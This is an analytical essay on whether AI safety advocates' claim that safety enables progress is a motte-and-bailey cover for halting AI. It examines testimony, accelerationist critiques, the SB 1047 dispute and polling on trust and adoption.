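# The motte-and-bailey charge against pro-growth arguments for AI safety

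## The charge and how to test it

Critics bring the motte-and-bailey charge against advocates of AI safety, who try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. These advocates often argue that safety measures help technological progress or economic growth (the "enabling claim"). The critics say the advocates make this argument to legislators to hide their real aim, which is to stop AI. As evidence, they point out that many of the same people have signed letters asking for a pause, a temporary halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability. Others support a moratorium, a legal ban that lasts for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition, or predict that AI may kill everyone.

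Max Tegmark's appearance before US senators in October 2023 has most of the elements that give rise to the charge. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The senators had invited him to a forum on AI and innovation. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) told them that AI innovation "depends on regulation and oversight". His main example was nuclear power. He wrote that the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over thirty years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and that proper oversight could probably have prevented the accident. Seven months before the forum, his institute had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, then the state of the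 art.

Suppose a critic in the room holds up the letter and tells the senators that this man has come to stop innovation rather than help it. The letter was public knowledge, and the Washington Examiner headlined its story on the forum *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

### The castle and the doctrine

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term "motte and bailey" in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, a 2005 paper attacking postmodernist writing about truth and knowledge. The term comes from a type of medieval castle. The bailey was land enclosed by a ditch, pleasant to live on but hard to defend. The motte was a mound with a stone tower on it, unpleasant to live in but hard to capture. When raiders attacked in force, the occupants retreated to the tower until the raiders gave up, then returned to the bailey. In an argument, the bailey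 is a claim that its proponents want to make but can defend only weakly, and the motte is a claim they can defend easily but don't much care about.

Shackel's simplest cases involve a single ambiguous sentence. "Morality is socially constructed" sounds like radical relativism until the speaker explains that "morality" means people's beliefs about right and wrong, which of course their societies shape. He calls such a sentence a Troll's Truism because its trivially true reading lends credibility to an exciting but false one.

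He returned to the idea in a September 2014 post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, partly to correct people who had begun calling it a fallacy. A fallacy is an invalid argument, so a doctrine, which is a body of propositions, cannot be one. People can still use a motte-and-bailey doctrine to argue fallaciously, most crudely in the form "Motte, therefore Bailey". Such a doctrine does not always involve equivocation, since a speaker can move from the bold proposition to the mild one without changing the meaning of any word.

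Some people had defended whole movements against the motte-and-bailey accusation by noting that one member made the bold claim and a different member made the mild one. That is a good defence against a charge of fallacy, because a fallacy needs a single argument. Shackel thinks it fails against a charge of holding a motte-and-bailey doctrine, because people who profess the same doctrine can cover for each other, some pushing the bold claims while others defend the mild ones.

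The blogger Scott Alexander brought the idea to a much larger audience that November in the Slate Star Codex post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). He described someone who makes a bold statement, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the argument is over. In one of his examples, which is related to AI, believers in a technological "singularity" defend the word as meaning only that future technology will be unimaginably strange, but otherwise use it for a specific scenario of runaway machine intelligence.

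Alexander also warned accusers about the opposite error, the "weak man", in which a critic attacks a real but unrepresentative view from the other side. A defender who sticks to the mildest claim and a critic who attacks the most extreme one can trade these two accusations indefinitely. He advised dropping the vague word at the centre of the dispute and arguing about specific propositions.

By 2020 journalists were applying the term to slogans about policing and border walls. RealClearInvestigations (2020) described the motte as a "slick sales pitch" for a package that contains more than the buyer expected. This use is looser than Shackel's, in which advocates retreat to the motte when challenged, because a salesman starts with the pitch before anyone has objected. A critic who calls the enabling claim a front could mean either. Showing the first requires a record of retreat under challenge,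 while showing the second requires some sign that the advocate hid the rest of the package.

### The two camps

Advocates of AI safety disagree about a lot, but they share a worry that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. There is less agreement on how to respond. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats restraint as one of three requirements for safe development, alongside better safety techniques and better ways of measuring risk. Since then, "pacing" has become the usual word for deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI (the most capable general systems at a given time) is developed, without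 necessarily stopping it.

Accelerationists, including the online movement e/acc (short for "effective accelerationism"), want developers to build AI as fast as possible and oppose most rules that would slow it. Some opponents of a pause still take the danger seriously. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) accepts a moderate risk to humanity's survival but argues that never building superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would be worse. It argues that a pause would break the momentum of investment, and that progress might take a very long time to restart. Others attack the people who warn about AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), which is hostile to these accusers, describes social media users who claim that the warnings are part of a paid influence campaign.

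The camps partly overlap. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) makes the enabling claim from the accelerationist side in its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

### The charge in premises

At full strength the charge runs like this:

1. The advocate tells lawmakers and the public that safety enables progress. This is the modest claim.
2. The advocate also holds that companies should stop developing frontier AI. This is the bold claim.
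3. Much of the progress in question would come from frontier AI, so whoever wants to stop frontier AI wants less progress.
4. When someone challenges the bold claim, the advocate falls back on the modest one, and takes up the bold one again once the challenge has passed.
5. The best explanation of this behaviour is that the advocate wants to stop frontier AI and uses the modest claim as cover.

Therefore, listeners should treat "safety enables progress" as part of a campaign to stop frontier AI, and give it no weight of its own.

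Anyone can check premises 1 and 2 against transcripts and lists of signatures. Premise 3 is a claim about technology and economics, and Tegmark, for one, rejects it. He told the senators that the AI systems of 2023, with further refinement, could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of. Whatever he intended, a halt at the frontier would have given up few benefits if he was right and many if he was badly wrong.

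Premise 4 distinguishes a motte-and-bailey charge from a complaint about mixed messages. To establish it, the critic needs a sequence of statements with a challenge in the middle, not just two quotations in tension. Such a sequence is harder to find than a signature. An obvious alternative to premise 5 is that the advocate believes both claims and gives each audience the one it cares about.

The motte-and-bailey metaphor also fits this case imperfectly. "Morality is socially constructed" is one sentence with two readings, whereas "safety enables progress" and "stop frontier AI" are plainly different claims that share the label "AI safety". A senator who agrees with the modest claim may think well of AI safety in general, and later find that her name is being used to support a moratorium. This matches Shackel's wider kind of case, a body of beliefs with a dull core and more exciting claims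 around it. Critics slip into weak-manning most easily in cases of this kind, because the label covers many people.

A bailey must also be hard to defend. A critic who puts "stop frontier AI" in the bailey assumes that the case for stopping is weak, which is what the two camps disagree about. An advocate who is willing to defend a halt openly and at length against any critic is not treating it as a bailey.

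Even a sound version of the charge would not settle whether the enabling claim is true. Whether better oversight would have spared the American nuclear industry, for example, depends on facts about reactors and voters, not on Tegmark's motives.

### Three different faults

People who make the charge tend to conflate inconsistency, equivocation and insincerity, but an advocate can be guilty of any one of them without the other two.

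Inconsistency means making claims that cannot both be true. An engineer might tell one audience that every safety rule speeds AI up, and tell another that a ten-year ban on training large models, which she counts as a safety rule, would set AI back a decade. These claims conflict, but she uses her words in the same sense both times and believes what she says. She has never compared the two claims.

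Equivocation means using one phrase in two senses. A lobbyist might argue that safety enables progress, because crash tests made people willing to buy cars. He then argues that a halt to frontier training is a safety measure, so a halt would enable progress. This argument fails because in the car example "safety" means testing a product before it is sold, while in the AI example it means not making the product. Still, the lobbyist may be sincere, his claims are consistent with each other, and his conclusion might be true for some other reason.

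Real testimony sometimes comes close to this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a U.S. Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that "there is no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", because an AI system that harms people is not good AI (*Senate Hearing 118-108*). This is hard to dispute as a remark about what deserves to be called good AI, but a forecast that regulation will not slow companies down needs evidence that no definition can supply. Russell would be equivocating only if he used agreement on the definition to win agreement on the forecast. He then immediately asked for demanding rules, including forced recalls of systems that break them, so his listeners could at least see what they were being asked to accept.

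Insincerity means offering a reason that one does not hold. Imagine a campaigner who wants a pause because she fears extinction and who privately thinks safety rules do nothing for growth. She knows from polls that senators respond to growth, so she tells them the rules will help it. Suppose economists later find that the rules do help. Her claim was then true and compatible with her wish for a pause, and she used "growth" in its ordinary sense, but she still misled the senators about her reasons. If she had believed the growth argument and merely thought it less important than extinction, choosing it for that audience would have been ordinary advocacy.

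The usual shortcut in this debate is to quote two statements, show that they are hard to reconcile, and conclude that the speaker is lying. This treats often weak evidence of the first fault as proof of the third.

### Questions for a judge

Someone judging the charge can ask five questions in order. An early answer may settle the case or change what the later questions are about.

1. What did the speaker claim in each statement? Paraphrases such as "pro-growth" and "anti-AI" do most of the damage here. Tegmark quoted to the senators the passage in which the letter's signers said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. He also defined his terms: "innovation", for him, meant new ideas that make life better, and he said plainly that AI companies used the word for something else. A critic may dislike the definition, but he did not smuggle it in.

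2. Did the same speaker make both statements? If not, the charge against that person fails, and the critic has to show instead that both speakers adhere to one doctrine, which is more than moving in the same circles. Dates matter as well. State legislators who wrote the first American AI safety laws have since asked frontier companies to agree on a framework for pacing, according to a press release from the California Senate. A politician who moves from a milder demand to a bolder one has not retreated to a motte.

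3. Can both statements be true? This settles inconsistency and nothing else. A judge who finds the two claims compatible still has to ask whether the speaker believed them, and one who finds them incompatible has not yet found a liar.

4. Is the exception for AI principled? Many advocates want faster progress in most fields and slower progress in this one. A principled exception rests on some feature that the speaker can name, that frontier AI has and ordinary technologies lack, and that would lead the speaker to the same conclusion about any other technology that had it. Tegmark's candidate is uncontrollability. An exception that shifts whenever someone offers a counterexample suggests that the speaker settled on the conclusion first.

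5. Did the speaker hide the bold claim, or retreat from it when challenged? Tegmark brought up the pause letter himself, near the start of his statement, and asked the government to refuse licences for uncontrollable AI until it could be certain of adequate safeguards. He later told the Washington Examiner that he had tried to raise superintelligence at the forum and that another speaker had recommended leaving it alone. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further before the same series of forums that December: Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that humanity should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. And KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, wrote in public that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than the risk of stopping AI too much.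 It would be hard to convict any of the three of concealment. An advocate who talked to senators about growth, signed a call for a moratorium elsewhere, and said when asked about it that she had only ever wanted sensible testing would be in a different position, especially if she were campaigning for the moratorium again a month later.

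## What accelerationists have said

Accelerationists rarely use the phrase "motte and bailey". They usually make the charge in other words, and the accusation differs depending on the wording. Several critics say that safety advocates lie about their aims, but the oldest version of the complaint includes no accusation of dishonesty.

### The Luddite award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, created an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. *The 2015 ITIF Luddite Award Nominees*, published on 21 December 2015, listed ten nominees, including "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners against genetically modified food, and states that had banned red light cameras. ITIF called them all neo-Luddites, after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms, and said they do their damage by convincing policymakers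 that innovation causes social problems.

Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark (2015) replied three days later with *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, published on the website of Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. They wrote that their movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation", which is an early enabling claim. They argued that if researchers failed to learn how to control AI, an accident could dent public confidence and slow the whole field. They gave the stock market "Flash Crash" as an example of such a failure. They also pointed out that biology and chemistry had flourished after governments banned biological and chemical weapons.

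*Artificial Intelligence Alarmists Win ITIF's Annual Luddite Award* (2016) reports that the alarmists won the public vote with 27%. Robert Atkinson, the think tank's president, acknowledged that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were not personally Luddites, but complained that their talk of doom would spook policymakers and the public into supporting less AI research.

That is a prediction about funding, not an allegation of inconsistency, equivocation or insincerity. Russell and Tegmark had already replied that investment in AI had reached a record during two years of alarm. Perhaps it would have grown faster without the warnings, but after the boom of the following decade it is hard to believe that much was lost.

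Later events weakened the reply in another respect. In its pause letter of March 2023, the same institute said that governments should "institute a moratorium" if AI companies did not act quickly, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. A critic can now contrast the 2015 sentence with that letter, but more than seven years and much technical progress separate the two, so a change of mind explains the difference at least as well as concealment does. Still, anyone who took the 2015 sentence as a promise never to ask for a slowdown would have been wrong.

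### Baptists, bootleggers and enemies

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI companies, divided the people who want AI restricted into two groups by motive, borrowing a distinction that economists draw from the prohibition of alcohol. The "Baptists" sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity. The "Bootleggers" are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source competitors, whose models anyone can download and modify. He argued that Bootleggers tend to win, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted it to break up the big American banks, but the banks came out of it larger.

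Up to this point in Andreessen's argument, only the Bootleggers are insincere. But he then suggested that anyone who receives a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger too, which would make most professional safety researchers insincere simply because they are paid. The same test would also discredit his own optimism. He conceded that questioning people's motives is not enough, and went on to argue that AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive.

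The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs annotated the essay and accused Andreessen of a bait-and-switch of his own. Andreessen calls AI tutors "infinitely compassionate" when describing the benefits, but when discussing danger he says AI is only code, with no more wishes than a toaster. The two descriptions are compatible, since a program that wants nothing could still behave patiently. But such a program could also behave destructively, and Andreessen's reassurance depends on ruling that out.

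That October, Andreessen (2023) published a broader attack, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which argued that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. He reasoned that populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth. He concluded that slowing AI costs lives, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This is about the strongest statement anyone has made of the charge's third premise, that whoever wants to stop frontier AI wants less progress.

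The manifesto then describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, and lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among its names, alongside "de-growth". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped at the lives AI could save.

It is unclear what fault Andreessen is alleging with the list. It gives a dozen phrases for one thing, which is almost the reverse of equivocation. The manifesto opens with "We are being lied to", which sounds like a charge of insincerity. But Andreessen later writes that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and that those whom the ideas have "captured" hold mistaken values, so presumably they mean what they say. The list does put everyone who talks about risk into a single doctrine. Shackel's point that believers in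 one doctrine can cover for each other would apply to them only if they share one, and Andreessen offers no evidence that a content moderator and an advocate of shrinking the economy do.

The manifesto's "patron saints" include the founders of e/acc, who post as Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. They have been more precise about what they oppose. According to The New Atlantis, both say they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called such work valuable and added, "we also want the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". So even e/acc's founders accept a modest version of the enabling claim, but they object to the people who make it.

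### "True intentions"

The charge became most personal in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made the enabling claim for it in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a reply to a critic in Congress. He wrote that innovation and public safety were not merely compatible goals but "complementary". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, co-sponsored the bill.

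On 26 May 2024 the technology writer Daniel Jeffries published a long post on X about Hendrycks. Jeffries said he had listened to Hendrycks for a few hours and found him charming, measured and intelligent, but also "incredibly dangerous" because he could lie convincingly about his intentions. Hendrycks believed there was an 80% chance that AI would kill everyone, Jeffries wrote, and anyone who kept that number in mind would easily see the "true intentions" behind the bill. He listed three: to reserve advanced AI for a few companies under a government agency, to destroy open-source AI, and to make developers liable forever for what other people did with their models.

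He also quoted a clause in the bill that required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, including copies and derivatives. Nobody can switch off copies that strangers have downloaded, so Jeffries read this as a ban on releasing advanced models openly. Another clause he quoted counted an ability as hazardous even if it would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. Hendrycks had circulated an infographic with the claim that the bill protected open-source AI and modified models. Jeffries called this claim an intentional fabrication. He also dismissed the bill's proposed advisory council for open-source AI, saying it could protect nothing.

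This is an outright allegation of insincerity. The legal points are the stronger part of the argument, and they do not depend on what Hendrycks believed. If the shutdown clause covered downloaded copies, the bill threatened open models.

The 80% figure is much weaker evidence of a hidden motive than Jeffries thinks. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has reason to want precautions against catastrophe, which was the bill's declared purpose, so the figure fits that purpose at least as well as a hidden one. It does suggest that Hendrycks might have been willing to accept serious damage to open-source AI. An open-source developer could fairly worry about that, but it wouldn't show that he was seeking the damage.

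The number was also public. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a persistent critic of AI "doomers", listed it among Hendrycks's statements from 2023 in a year-end review for Techdirt, *2024* (2024). Jeffries himself reported that Hendrycks had openly described his strategy of working with policymakers on grassroots legislation, but still took his calm manner as a disguise. Most "doomers", Jeffries wrote, expose the flaws in their logic within about a minute, and Hendrycks was unusual in not doing so. It is hard to think of a way Hendrycks could have spoken that Jeffries would have counted in his favour.

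Brian Chau, who ran Alliance for the Future, a group opposed to AI regulation, made the same inference more briefly. In *Block SB 1047* (2024), published in his newsletter, he wrote that the Center for AI Safety believes AI research is likely to lead to extinction, and that "consequently" the bill was designed to harm AI research itself.

Wiener had promised that start-ups could keep innovating unimpeded because only large developers would have duties. Chau had a better answer to this. The bill covered models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, or with similar performance. Because computing gets cheaper and models get larger every year, Chau expected the rule to cover at least one model within a year and a wide range of them within about four. If he was right, the enabling claim would have become less true over time, regardless of anyone's motives.

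Chau went on to allege deception when Wiener amended the bill that August. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* (2024) grants that the amendments improved the bill, especially on criminal liability, but takes their lateness as a sign of bad faith. Chau also pointed out that the Center for AI Safety had advertised the "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division", the regulator that the bill would have created, although the new text provided for a "Board of Frontier Models". Dean Ball, a policy analyst who also opposed the bill, agreed in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024) that the division still existed "in all but name" and kept most of its important functions. This is better evidence of misleading conduct than anything in Jeffries's post, because a reader can compare the announcement with the text. But it concerns only the description of one regulator, and falls far short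 of showing a hidden plan to stop AI.

Chau came closest to describing a motte-and-bailey in From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety*. Once the bill met resistance, he wrote, its supporters tried to "pivot" and present it as a bill about bioterrorism instead of one about slowing AI research. He called AI safety a movement that had become "nebulous on purpose". This is a charge of equivocation as well as insincerity, since the movement's name would mean whatever was easiest to defend at the time. He supported it by quoting Malo Bourgon's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which said that many people at other organisations agreed with it but "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message".

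Chau's account includes a bold claim, a challenge and a retreat, but he does not show the supporters returning to the bold claim after the pressure eased. He also compares the shift to a politician courting the party's base in a primary and everybody else in the general election, which most voters would regard as normal. The quotation is more awkward for the safety movement because it comes from inside the movement. But it is not attributed to a particular person whose public and private statements could be compared.

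### Money and messages

By November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had taken up the accusation. He wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported the claim in the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

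The poll does not establish that, because China and the United States differ in their media, politics and recent economic history, any of which could produce such a gap. The funding figures are more solid, but they show who pays for the warnings, not whether the people giving them are sincere. A donor who sincerely feared extinction would spend money in the same way. Sacks says that donors bought a climate of opinion but, strictly speaking, he does not accuse any particular speaker of any of the three faults.

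Open Philanthropy, the largest of the funders, responded with its own enabling claim. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could "accelerate science, fuel economic growth, and expand human knowledge", and that managing its risks would help to realise those benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about AI because of cheating, bias and lost jobs, rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about.

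Weiss-Blatt has made an accusation about recruitment that somewhat resembles the motte-and-bailey charge. In an endnote to the Techdirt review, she wrote that the movement's recruiting at elite universities could be called "bait-and-switch", because students come to help the poor or animals and end up working on AI doom. This fits the looser, "slick sales pitch" sense of motte-and-bailey, which doesn't require anyone to retreat when challenged.

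In his 2026 letter to readers, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online education company Coursera, objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. He says he respects the intellectual honesty of anyone sincerely concerned about human extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He cites a British study in which warnings of extinction largely failed, while warnings about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage resonated better, and he tells readers to expect a flood of such arguments. If Ng is right, Adelstein's defence is weaker than it looks, since campaigners may now be spreading the everyday fears as well.

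Ng says that he finds AI-enabled warfare alarming and any job losses tragic, but he condemns the one-sided use of such concerns, for example by big AI companies that call AI dangerous in order to block competition from open-source projects. He judges the "anti-AI coalition" by whether it holds a consistent position or promotes whatever seems likely to sway the public at a given moment. He suspects insincerity and treats inconsistency as a symptom of it. But campaigners can sincerely believe messages that they also know to be effective, and Ng himself shares several of the worries that he expects them to exploit.

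In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Dean Ball described a real coalition of this kind. The youth group Encode Justice, another of the bill's co-sponsors, had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Some of these actors dismissed the possibility of catastrophe and supported the bill because they disliked AI. Nobody in such an alliance need be lying, but a legislator would be wrong to assume that everyone who signed was worried about catastrophe.

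Jeffries thinks Hendrycks's estimate reveals a hidden plan, but it is the kind of frank statement about extinction that Ng says he respects.

Ng also compares AI with nuclear power. He argues that oil companies spread fear of nuclear energy for years, which led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. Andreessen and Tegmark agree that losing nuclear power was a disaster, but Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, while Tegmark blamed too little oversight.

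### After Coxon's resignation

Most of these accusations returned together in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread on X about the dangers of AI, which drew 173 million views within weeks. In the same period Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, published his own estimate of the risk of extinction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people widely took Hubinger's post as either a communications gaffe or calculated "fear marketing". These explanations conflict over whether he was sincere, since someone who commits a gaffe usually means what he says. Axios pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and other leading figures had given similar estimates for years, well before the planned share sale.

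Tyler Johnston studied the backlash as it happened. He works for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, so he was examining attacks on his own side. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected over 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. In four of these, the accounts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", tied AI safety to the "woke left", attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, or argued that existing liability law could take the place of new regulation. Each line of attack was long-standing and spiked straight after Coxon resigned.

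Much of the posting came from accounts tied to the AI industry or the White House. Johnston names a16z, the All-In podcast, the White House itself, Chau's old group Alliance for the Future, and two political groups affiliated with the industry, Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action. But he also found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think warnings about AI are industry hype.

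Johnston concludes that the accusation of running a concerted messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". The evidence for shared interests is good, but the evidence for coordination is weaker, because a thread that so many people saw would have set off a burst of criticism even if the critics had never spoken to each other. An accusation can also be true when the accuser has a stake in the outcome. Johnston partly accepts this one, writing that many well-funded groups are trying to get their message about AI risk to the public and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

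The backlash also shows how far the popular version of the charge has moved from accusing anyone of a motte-and-bailey. Calling people a "doomer cult" implies that they believe what they say. The claim about liability law belongs to an ordinary, reasonable policy debate. Only the posts that describe the warnings as a paid operation, whether for left-wing causes or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, accuse anyone of insincerity.

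### What a sponsor will ask for next

Dean Ball made the most persuasive version of the charge, which can hold even if no one lied. He is not an accelerationist of Andreessen's kind, since he said he would change his views on regulation if the evidence of danger changed. In *SB 1047 is Amended* he wrote that everyone knew which direction the bill pointed for open models, and that he wished its supporters were "more transparent about this". He added that he believed them when they called the bill a bare minimum, though that description presumably means they would like more regulation.

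The argument is roughly that a vote for a bill is also a vote for whatever the bill makes easier. SB 1047 would have created a board that could issue guidelines, which Ball expected to harden into rules. It would also have required developers to report to the state's attorney general every year on how their safety plans might fall short. Open-model developers would have had to admit that their models were less secure than closed ones, and Ball predicted that others would use the admission against them. The groups that helped write the first bill would probably help write a later one, so their ultimate aims are evidence of what the later bill would contain. Lawmakers who would oppose the later bill have a reason to hesitate over the first, but they can weigh that reason only if they know the groups' aims.

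Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024) gives an example from earlier that year, when the Center for AI Safety proposed stringent regulation of models trained with more than 10^23 operations. That threshold was a thousand times lower than the one in SB 1047, and Llama 2, which Meta had already released for anyone to download, was above it. A written proposal like this is much better evidence of future demands than an extinction probability, because it contains the policy its supporters want, whereas a critic has to guess what policy someone who says "80%" would want.

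The history of the Future of Life Institute gives the argument some support. In 2015 Russell and Tegmark denied any wish to slow AI research, and they were probably sincere. But a reader would have predicted what followed more accurately by ignoring the denial and asking what people with their fears would want once AI became powerful.

A forecast of what advocates will demand doesn't show what they will get. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and every later bill would have needed its own majority. A legislator who rejects a good first bill for fear of a bad second one is predicting that she and her colleagues will be unable to reject the second. Legislatures do sometimes fail to stop the later bill, particularly when the first law creates an agency with an interest in expanding, but the critic has to argue this case by case.

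Lawmakers also have the same claim to know what a bill's opponents want. If a16z objects to the details of a safety bill, lawmakers would want to know that its co-founder has listed "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology, because that suggests how the firm will respond to the next draft. Ball was unusually open about his aims. He had called Anthropic's requested amendments sensible, and Wiener had adopted many of them. Ball still opposed the amended bill, and admitted that part of his reaction may have come from facing "any compromise" on a bill he had always thought fundamentally flawed.

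## What "safety enables progress" can mean

A lawmaker who agrees that safety enables progress may have agreed to very little, because the phrase can stand for at least four claims:

- The trust claim: safety measures lead people to trust AI, and people who trust it use it more.
- The backlash claim: preventing a disaster prevents a public reaction that would halt the technology.
- The product claim: techniques that researchers develop to make AI safer also make it more useful.
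- The survival claim: people can benefit from growth only if they are still alive and in control.

Someone can believe any one of these and reject the other three.

### Trust and adoption

Elizabeth Kelly made the trust claim in July 2024 as the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing AI models and writing voluntary guidance. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, mentioned the pause letter and asked what she would say to people who think safety means slowing AI down. Kelly answered that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation" (transcript in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). Allen agreed, and said that far fewer people would buy an electric car if it had a 10% chance of bursting into flames.

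Most of the polling concerns the middle of Kelly's chain, from trust to adoption. Ipsos surveyed 3,727 British adults for the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), and the most common barrier to using AI, named by 38%, was lack of trust in its content. Only 26% of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of people who had never used it. The institute concludes that trust and use reinforce each other. If so, some of the gap exists because using AI made people less afraid of it, not because of any safety measure.

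American figures support the same conclusion. In another letter to readers, *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, Andrew Ng cites a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 70% of Americans who rarely use AI said trust was an issue, while 55% named motivation and access.

But use has also grown quickly among people who don't trust AI. In a survey of more than 49,000 developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, although 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it (*Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025, as reported by ADTmag, 2026). A Quinnipiac University poll of American adults found that the share using AI for research had risen from 37% to 51%, while only 21% trusted the results (The Decoder, *Americans are using AI more than ever while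 trusting it less*).

So people do not need to trust AI before they adopt it. A programmer can run AI-written code and see whether it works. Trust probably matters more where checking is hard or a mistake does serious harm, as in medicine. Adoption might have been even faster if people had trusted the tools, but the polls can't show whether it would have been, because AI also became much more capable over the same period.

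The step from safety to trust has less support. The Tony Blair Institute cites earlier British surveys in which people were more comfortable with AI that came with safeguards such as data security and human oversight. In a Pew survey of Americans reported by The Next Web (2026), 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, but 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively, which weakens the argument for regulation. Many safety advocates also worry about something other than what the public distrusts. The barrier in Britain was distrust of AI content, and testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon would not reassure a user who thinks its answers are wrong.

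Ng accepts that distrust slows adoption but blames that distrust partly on hype about AI's dangers, much of it from leading AI companies. If he is right, an advocate who makes the trust claim to senators and predicts extinction on television undermines her own argument. She could reply that people should trust only AI that deserves it. The Tony Blair Institute also says that trust must be "justified", though it rejects the idea that the government should pause its AI plans until public attitudes improve.

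Advocates still make the trust claim, even though governments have become less keen on regulation. Digital Watch's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (2026) records a February 2026 panel at which Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, called trust "the fuel of innovation". She pointed out that businesses are wary of adopting AI because their customers may sue them if it goes wrong. The moderator, Trevor Hughes, said that President Benjamin Harrison and his wife were so afraid of the White House's new electric lights in 1891 that they hired an electrician to work the switches. He concluded that people won't use what they don't trust, although the Harrisons did use the lights by having someone else take the risk.

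### Disaster and backlash

Kelly also made the backlash claim, telling Allen that an accident can be one of the biggest blockers to innovation. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) argues at length that one large disaster, perhaps a cyberattack or a biological weapon, could turn the public against AI and lead to rules harsh enough to cripple the American industry. It proposes fairly modest precautions: government experts who can evaluate advanced models, a central system for reporting incidents, and emergency plans that officials and companies prepare together.

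The article's main evidence is the decline of nuclear power, which was also Tegmark's main evidence in the Senate. Safety advocates blame accidents for the decline, while Ng blames exaggerated fear spread by oil companies.

In the United States the decline began before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. Utilities placed their last reactor order for decades in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, as the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey points out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s but only around 3% after the oil shocks, leaving utilities with far too many power stations. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the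 accident, which was ruinous for anyone borrowing to build a reactor.

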